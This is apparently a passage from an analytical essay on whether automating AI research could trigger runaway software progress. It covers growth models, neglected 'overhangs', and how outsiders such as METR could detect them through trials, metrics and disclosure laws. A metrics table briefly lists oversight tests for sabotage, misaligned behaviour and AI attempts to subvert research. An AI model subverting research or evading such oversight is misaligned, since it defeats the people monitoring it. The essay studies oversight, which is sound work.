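If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as AI improves. If *r* is below 1, growth slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than AI's ability to find them. Suppose the first doubling of performance takes a year. With an *r* of 0.7, the next two doublings take 1.35 and 1.81 years. With an *r* of 1.3, they take 0.85 and 0.73 years, and if the pattern never changed, performance would become infinite after 6.8 years. Physical limits would bring *r* below 1 before that happened, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

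### After an eightfold jump

Suppose a neglected line of research catches up and brings an eightfold gain almost at once. What happens next depends on where the gain came from.

A catch-up may draw on the same stock of ideas that later research would have used. For example, a laboratory might find in a few weeks a series of training improvements that its staff would otherwise have found over several years. AI would then be eight times better at research, but the remaining ideas would be harder to find. Growth afterwards would be 8^(1 − 1/r) times its earlier rate, which is about 0.4 times if *r* is 0.7 and 1.6 times if *r* is 1.3.

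Growth would have reached even the higher rate anyway once AI became eight times better, so the jump only brings all later progress forward by the time an eightfold improvement would have taken. If performance had been about to double in a year, that time would be 2.6 years with an *r* of 1.3 and 4.2 years with an *r* of 0.7.

Alternatively, the gain may make researchers more effective without adding to the stock of ideas. AI systems might learn to choose experiments so well that they get eight times as much out of the same chips. Growth is then eight times as fast at first, whatever *r* is, and each later improvement takes an eighth of the time it would have taken. With an *r* of 0.7, growth still slows down, but it returns to its old rate only after performance has improved 128-fold, which takes 2.5 years instead of 20.

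| Growth rate compared with before the jump | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a jump that used up easy ideas | 0.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Right after a jump in researchers' effectiveness | 8 times | 8 times |
| After a jump in effectiveness and a further eightfold improvement | 3.3 times | 12.9 times |

These figures assume that doubling effort doubles the speed of progress. If the jump works like having eight times as many researchers, and they get in each other's way as much as in the earlier examples (a λ of 0.4), growth rises only 2.3-fold at first. Crowding doesn't change the threshold of 1, because *r* already includes its effect.

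A catch-up in research judgement would probably be closer to a jump in effectiveness. A neglected line of research has its own easy ideas, and using them up needn't make a better training algorithm harder to find. Reasoning training was a mixture, since it used up a good idea about how to train models but also gave laboratories better coding assistants. Premise 5 therefore doesn't depend on *r* being above 1. Even with a lower *r*, a catch-up could bring a few years of much faster progress.

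An eightfold gain in one part of research speeds up research as a whole by less than eightfold. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a project as a set of tasks that must all be done, some by machines and some by people. In the short run, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1% times their share of research spending. Suppose machines do half the tasks at the same cost as people, and then become eight times as productive. With fairly strong bottlenecks (an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5), progress becomes 2.2 times as fast. The machines' share of spending falls from 50% to 26%, so the next 1% improvement speeds up progress less. Even infinitely productive machines would make progress only four times as fast.

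Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect "growth spurts" in AI, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. A spurt can also end because the part that AI is speeding up has little room left to improve. If the code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum possible speed, automated research can at most double its speed.

### Estimates of *r*

Many discussions of *r* draw on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. For algorithms in general, for instance, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while measures of the programming workforce grew about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate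 and compares it with several others.

| Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range, where published |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| AI efficiency, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Linear programming, used for planning problems | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the study | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Learning games from limited play | 1.6 | |
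| Training language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges span 1. Forethought raised its own figure to between 1 and 4, allowing up to a doubling for each of two things that efficiency measures miss, which are techniques that developers apply after training and abilities that earlier models lacked. It then lowered the figure to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year in the historical data and wouldn't in this scenario. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1.

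Counting computing power as part of research effort can by itself change the answer. Tadepalli's estimate of *r*, 1.07, divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in laboratory staff of 0.86 a year, both in logarithmic units. The stock of AI chips grew faster than staff, by about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 in the same units. If computing power had made up half of research effort, effort would have grown by about 1.03 a year and *r* would be 0.9.

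Forethought also expects a large jump in the pace of software progress before the feedback has much effect. A laboratory that has finished training a model can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and the number will grow as models get larger. Forethought's rough guess is that the doubling time for software could fall from six months to one or two. Starting from one month, an *r* of 3 would shorten the next doublings to 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With an *r* of 0.7 they would lengthen, but software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. Progress in the first year after such a jump would therefore be very fast whether *r* was above or below the threshold.

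### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Forethought treats a new ability as equivalent to some gain in efficiency, which implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that by this reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates *efficiency*, the amount of work a chip can do on tasks AI can already perform, from *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can perform at all.

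The table uses his formula and his main estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It shows total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| AI labour available | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human staff | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 times the human staff | 5.5 | 32.5 |

With half the tasks automated, ten times as much AI labour adds little, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do more tasks but the amount of AI labour doesn't grow, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, each with its own version of *r* above 1.

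Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. For capability, he uses METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software rather than computing power. He also ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range for each input. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and only the capability return was above 1 in another 37%. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

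The capability figure may be too high for research as a whole. It comes from 96 tasks whose difficulty METR measured by how long skilled people took. An AI that can handle longer programming tasks may not be equally better at deciding which question to study, and if a few such tasks are hard to automate, they could hold back everything else. A hidden overhang would matter most in this model if it affected these bottlenecks. If laboratories found an easy way to teach research judgement, AI could take over those tasks and output would jump. Output would keep accelerating afterwards only if efficiency also improved fast enough.

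Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. In one of the studies he uses, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined a gain in training efficiency of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold came from changes that help more as computing power grows. Counting only that 2.6-fold gain would put *r* at about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic for a laboratory that already has an enormous number of chips, because it could still discover new methods that work at that scale. But the estimate suggests that software progress could slow sharply if computing power stopped growing.

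### Wider feedback loops

AI can also improve itself through other industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none would alone.

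Suppose that a 1% improvement in either AI software or chips raises yearly progress in that technology by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each makes 1.1% more progress the next year, so both accelerate.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research, so it doesn't show how close anyone is to that point.

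Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They assume *r* is 1. If AI software becomes 2.7 times as efficient, models gain about 6.5 points on the index. For the feedback to sustain itself, those points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. The researchers estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so 6.5 points would make research less than twice as productive.

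They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has recently been rising. A catch-up in research judgement could raise it further, because each later improvement in the models would then save more research time. An overhang could plausibly start a self-sustaining acceleration this way, but only if the catch-up affected every later generation of models. A one-time increase in research productivity would speed up progress without strengthening the feedback.

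*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. For example, if each improvement at a laboratory leads to another 0.6 times as large there, the gains add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 times the original. But if there are three such laboratories, and each improvement also leads to one 0.25 times as large at each of the two rivals, every round of improvement across the field is 1.1 times as large as the last, so the gains keep growing. A laboratory that kept a catch-up gain secret could therefore gain a lead while slowing the field's feedback.

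### Computing power and time

If a laboratory can't substitute extra thinking for experiments, adding automated researchers soon stops helping. Suppose researchers and experimental computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises eightfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total research effort rises 1.8-fold, and no number of researchers could more than double it. With an elasticity of 2, it rises 3.7-fold and has no ceiling.

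In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how laboratories changed their mix of researchers and computing power as the relative price of the two changed. Their estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether experiments must grow with the main training runs to stay useful.

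As a middle case, if the elasticity is exactly 1 and half of research effort is computing power that doesn't grow, making AI researchers twice as productive raises total effort by only about 41%. Growth then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than above 1. Most of the central estimates in the table above are too low to meet that condition.

Forethought offers several reasons to be less pessimistic. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the computing power needed per experiment fell as fast as researchers' productivity rose, the threshold would return to 1. Laboratories can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments on bugs and poor designs.

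These are good reasons to expect some gain from a fixed number of chips, but they apply best to methods that behave the same way at every model size. If a method has to be tested in the largest model the chips can train, more efficient software lets the laboratory train a better model, but the test still takes all the chips.

Training time is a related limit, since the largest runs take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the feedback can work. Laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

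In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models leave out another limit. In these models, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test one change before designing the next. How many researchers a project can use at once depends on what Trammell calls *parallelization technology*, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

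If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual threshold for *r* still applies. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

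He expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, so the limit might hardly matter for a few years. He also says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

### Would automated researchers go where people don't?

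Cheap automated researchers could also work on other neglected lines of research. If they caught up in several at once, the combined gain might be much larger than the gain from the first. But they might instead work on topics that are already crowded. The best evidence so far comes from scientists who use AI tools, not from AI systems that choose their own topics.

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models AI as a tool for filling gaps between known results. If scientists know a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, the AI can work out the effect at 30 but not at 100. Scientists earn more when other people can use their results, so they have a reason to choose questions that leave gaps the AI can fill, which Gans calls "working to the AI".

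Suppose a scientist would normally pick a question three steps away from existing knowledge. If the AI can fill gaps of only half a step, the scientist ignores it. If it can fill gaps of two steps, the scientist may settle for a question two steps away, and if it can fill gaps of five, the scientist can go five steps out. Better AI can therefore make research less adventurous before making it more adventurous. But an adventurous question isn't necessarily a neglected one, and an AI that does research itself wouldn't have to fit the role Gans gives it.

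Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, add competition and find a nearly opposite pattern. AI makes it easier for a firm to combine ideas from distant fields, so at first firms choose bolder projects. But AI also helps their rivals, so something better replaces each new product sooner. Under some conditions, firms return to safer projects once automation passes a certain level. Fast automated research could therefore make rival firms even less willing to do work that pays off only later.

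In the largest study of what scientists have actually done, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao and colleagues examined 41 million natural science papers. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the study found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in output.

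The narrowing is also small compared with the increase in output. If a topic's share of papers fell from 1% to 0.5% while the total number tripled, the topic would still get 50% more papers. A neglected topic could therefore partly catch up even if researchers mostly chose popular ones. But the extra output wouldn't help a topic that AI tools can't handle, for example because it has too little data.

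AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had a different effect. Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structure was already known with proteins that had no structural information before AlphaFold2's release. Bazzichi and colleagues report that basic research on the second group later increased relative to the first. AlphaFold2 made these less-studied proteins easier to work on by supplying the missing information. By contrast, a tool that only helps to analyse existing data is most useful where data is already plentiful.

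Automated AI researchers could remove other causes of neglect. They could change topics without the career penalty that human researchers face, and they could make small lines of research worth staffing. Suppose ten lines each warrant 1% of a laboratory's effort, but each needs at least five researchers to make progress. A laboratory with 100 researchers may reasonably pursue none of them. With the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, it could assign 100 to each line and start all ten in the same week.

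But a person or an AI still has to notice that the ten lines are worth 1% each. Trammell points out that copies of today's models have very similar biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. If every copy undervalues the same line, adding copies won't lead any of them to work on it. He expects laboratories to be able to make their AI researchers more varied than human teams, but they would have to invest in it.

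The ten lines of research would also compete with existing work for chips, so the laboratory would probably start with those that need few experiments. Some of the others could stay neglected no matter how cheap researchers became.

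## How outside observers could detect an overhang

A laboratory could neglect a useful line of research for years and then move thousands of artificial researchers into it within a week. Outsiders would want to know about the neglect before then, but published scores may not reveal it. A score of 5% by AI systems on a public test of research judgement could mean that few people have tried to raise it, that many have tried and failed, or that a company has reached 60% and told nobody.

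Counting the people who work on the problem isn't enough to detect an overhang either, because an observer also needs to know what more effort would achieve. The most reliable way to find out is to pay someone to work on the problem.

### Funding a trial

A funder could pay a small, capable team to work on a line of research with few researchers, or offer a prize for progress in it. It could then compare the gain per researcher-year with that of a similar team in a crowded line. A much larger gain in the neglected line would be the best evidence outsiders could produce of an overhang.

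A poor choice of measure can create that result on its own. With an *r* of 1, ten more researcher-years would double performance in a line of research that has had only ten, but improve it by 1% in a line that has had 1,000. Almost any new line would look good by this standard. The funder should judge both teams by the same practical result, such as how much they reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality.

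Suppose that ten people work on each line for two years, with these results:

| Reduction in computing power needed | Thin line | Crowded line |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 4% |
| Second year | 3% | 4% |
| Both years together | 22% | 8% |

In the first year the thin line gains five times as much per researcher-year, but in the second it falls behind. The thin line contained an overhang, and ten people used up most of it in the first year. A forecaster who expected every year to match the first would predict a 67% reduction after five years. If the later years were all like the second, the reduction would be 29%.

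The funder can also estimate in advance how often a line will be merely easy to start. If 20 out of 100 thin lines contain a large overhang, and a trial has a good first year in 80% of those lines and 30% of the others, then 16 lines with a large overhang and 24 without one will have a good first year. A good first year raises the chance of a large overhang from 20% to only 40%. If the gains continue into the second year in 70% of those 16 lines and 20% of the 24, a line with two good years has a 70% chance of containing a large overhang.

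A trial can also fail even if the method works. People who change fields tend to do worse at first, and a small team may not be able to afford models large enough for the method to help.

Prizes attract people whom a funder would never have thought to hire, but the total effort is hard to measure. If 1,000 teams each spend a tenth of a researcher-year on a contest, the total is 100 researcher-years, even if the winner reports only a few weeks of work. General progress in AI can also raise contest scores, as it probably did in the ARC Prize. The funder could allow for this by running the previous year's methods on the newest models.

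A trial in research judgement might not cost much. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts. A university group could train a freely available model on thousands of such pairs from old papers, then test it on papers published after its training. If a few weeks of work brought a large improvement, that would suggest the skill had lagged for lack of effort. But the improvement might not carry over to a laboratory's choices, because published papers mostly describe ideas that worked and most of the ideas a laboratory considers will fail.

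### Trying new methods on old models

Researchers have measured past overhangs by running later methods on old equipment, as with the 1989 digit network and the chess computers of the 1990s. Outsiders could do the same with language models that anyone can download. They would take a model from two years ago, add only methods that people could have used at the time, and measure how much it improves.

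For example, suppose a two-year-old model scored 20% on a set of research tasks when it came out and scores 35% with the added methods, while the best new model scores 60%. Then 15 of the 40 points of progress were already within reach two years ago. If researchers repeated the exercise every year and that share kept growing, it would suggest that the overhang was growing too.

The easiest mistake in measuring a past overhang is to include later progress by accident. Training an old model on reasoning written by a newer one may give it abilities that nobody could have given it at the time. Researchers also now know which methods worked, whereas a laboratory two years ago would have had to try many that didn't. Both problems make the old overhang look larger than it was.

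Even a careful test of this kind measures only past overhangs. It can show how often researchers miss large gains, which would help a funder replace the invented 20 in 100 with a measured rate, but it can't identify which method people are missing now.

### Watching staff, job advertisements and computing power

Observers can learn something about a company's effort without its permission. Chan and colleagues note that LinkedIn and similar sources show a company's staff numbers and hiring trends, and that outsiders can roughly estimate its computing use from its spending. Job advertisements could show whether it is hiring people to teach models judgement or only to improve coding tools.

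The most useful figure would be the share of computing power that a company uses to run AI on its own research, ideally broken down by task. A rise in that share relative to the share that serves customers would suggest more automation. If judging results was delaying most projects but received only 1% of the computing power, it would be worth testing whether more would help. The low share wouldn't yet be evidence of an overhang, since the company may have already found that more computing power doesn't help.

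Staff numbers are becoming a worse guide to research effort as AI agents do more of the work. One person with a hundred agents may put more effort into a problem than a team of ten did in 2023. Total staff numbers can also rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable at the tasks AI can't yet do. Job advertisements are often vague, and a company with a secret project has good reason to keep them vague.

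Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power. Chan and colleagues expect companies to track this carefully to control costs, but rate the information as highly sensitive. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even the computing power used for a model's initial training. Outside evaluators with special access can also have trouble getting this information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

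Financial filings may give outside observers some of the information they need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. An S-1 reports a company's total research spending, so it can't show whether one line of research is short of money.

### When researchers stop publishing

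In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

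Flyorov was right about the secrecy. American physicists had started withholding papers on fission in 1940. But the clue took well over a year to reach someone who understood it, and Soviet spies had already reported to Moscow on the British bomb project in 1941.

The silence also showed that many people were working on fission, so the field wasn't neglected. A similar silence in AI could reveal that a company had found an overhang and was closing it, but it wouldn't reveal one that everybody had missed.

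A lack of published research on a topic is harder to interpret in AI because the leading companies now publish so little overall. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed results on how models improve with scale in 2022. Such openness has since become rare.

Suppose a physicist in 1942 thought there was a 10% chance of a secret project. If journals had a 90% chance of ceasing to publish on the subject with a secret project and a 5% chance without one, seeing publication stop would raise the physicist's estimate to 67%. If publication on an AI topic also had a 90% chance of stopping with a secret project, but a 60% chance without one, seeing it stop would raise a 10% estimate to only 14%.

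Selective silence would be more informative. If several academics who worked on the same narrow topic joined one company and stopped publishing, while their new colleagues still published on related topics, an observer would have reason to be suspicious. But the academics might have moved to a different project or found that the idea didn't work.

### Fourteen measures of automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track automation, the pace of progress and human oversight in AI research. None measures an overhang directly, so the table groups them by how much they could help to find one. The last column gives Chan and colleagues' ratings of how sensitive each kind of information is.

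| Metric | Use in looking for an overhang | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Could help to reveal one** | | |
| Scores on AI research tasks | A large gain from a little extra training would suggest one | Low |
| Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams | Could show that AI is already good at work that people still do | Low to moderate |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | Could show a catch-up once it is under way | Low to moderate |
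| How researchers spend their time | Shows which tasks hold up the rest | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Shows which teams are small | Moderate to high |
| Computing power by activity | Shows which activities get little | High |
| **Mostly show current use** | | |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Show where staff think AI helps | Low |
| AI's role in major decisions | Shows whether managers use AI's judgement | High |
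| Computing's share of research spending | Shows a general shift from people to machines | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Show how much independence AI has | Moderate to high |
| **Mostly show how well people oversee AI** | | |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Little | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Little | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated research work | Little, though they show where checking is weak | Moderate to high |
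| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Little | Moderate to high |

Test scores are the easiest evidence to get, but existing tests mostly cover software engineering. Toner and colleagues rank research skills by level, from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a research programme. In January 2026 they knew of no tests for the top two levels. A realistic test would need a laboratory's code and records of past experiments, which companies keep private, and a model may already have seen any public version during training. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, because scores at the highest level may not appear until shortly before full automation.

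Trials with people are getting harder to run. METR (2026) had been measuring how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing their work with and without it. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the measured speed-up too low, which would happen if the developers who refused were those AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

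Surveys are cheap, but readers need to know how a company ran them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing a productivity estimate without explaining what it asked its staff or how long they spent on their answers. Even a perfect survey would mostly describe how people use AI today, as does Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work.

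Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI and how much goes to those designed mainly by people. This would show outsiders fairly directly whether managers trust AI's research judgement. But managers would probably start to trust it only after it had improved, so the measure would be more useful for confirming a catch-up than for predicting one.

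Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 14 metrics have the same weakness. They also warn that automating a final bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress yet hardly change the metrics. Suppose a research project consists of 100 sequential tasks that each take a person the same amount of time, and AI does each task 100 times as fast. Raising the share of tasks that AI does by five percentage points speeds up the project by about 11% if the share starts at 50%, but almost sixfold if it starts at 95%.

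Records of how researchers spend their time would be a better warning sign. Just before AI takes over the last five tasks, those tasks account for about 84% of the project's total time. An observer who had that figure would know where an overhang would matter most, but not whether one existed. A funder could then run a trial on those five tasks.

### What outsiders can get now

Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may release figures selectively to attract investors, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation for fear of regulation. Public tests provide a partial check. IFP reports that Anthropic's own measurements suggested its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

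California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use. According to IFP, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research.

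The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to disclose how much computing power they use for training. Toner and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 do little to reveal how far companies have automated AI research. They add that the AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. The documents that these laws require describe how companies plan to manage risks, but not which lines of research they have neglected.

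Bills before the US Congress would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The government might learn from these reports that an overhang was closing, but not about an overhang that the company itself hadn't noticed.

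Stricter rules might also discourage informal sharing. Toner and colleagues report that some people with government experience valued companies' willingness to share information informally, and worry that legal duties would give company lawyers more control over what is shared. IFP wants companies to publish much more about research trends but doesn't recommend forcing them to. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

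METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders their most detailed view so far. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of AI tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

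The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

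These findings can't show whether Anthropic has been closing an overhang, because either catching up on one neglected line of research or a broad improvement in coding agents could double the pace of progress. Most of the evidence that might distinguish these two causes is secret. Bot Mutiny reports that the material METR saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

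Anthropic's public statements can also sound firmer than its private ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

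Reviewers who see more of a company's evidence may have to publish less of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing. When METR looked much more closely at the pace of research, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication.

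METR took no payment for the assessment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Even so, a reviewer inside the company probably learns much more than anyone outside. A RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), concludes that guessing the level of automation from indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than monitoring by the laboratories. Language models largely drafted that report under human direction.

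METR mainly studied how fast Anthropic was improving and why. Finding an overhang would require different questions. METR could also ask researchers which promising ideas they had never tried, what resources a test would take, and why nobody had run one. If ten researchers independently named the same experiment and it needed few resources, the laboratory would have a good reason to run it.

### Whether to publicise a gap

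Anyone who finds strong evidence of an overhang in automated AI research has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing it would draw effort into the neglected line of research and might cause the burst of progress the finder wanted to warn about. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's assessment on similar grounds, though secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

One reply is that publicity may close the gap gradually. If several groups work on the line of research and publish their results, governments and other companies can see how fast it is moving. Waiting could also make the eventual jump larger. Suppose the missing method would give a twofold improvement today, and this factor grows by half each year because the method works better on larger models. After three years, the method would give almost a sevenfold improvement.

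But publicity doesn't guarantee gradual progress. Competing laboratories would all have a reason to start at once, and OpenAI has shown that it can redirect a lot of computing power within a week. Keeping the method secret may not help much either, because rivals who learn that something works have a better idea of where to look. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had published little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

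The finder could instead tell a government or an outside evaluator in confidence, or publish a test of the missing skill without the method for improving it. A public test would create a trend line, but it would also give laboratories a target to train on. Publicity is much harder to justify when every large laboratory could apply an easy trick the same week than when the gap would take years of work to close, since slow work would not allow a sudden jump.
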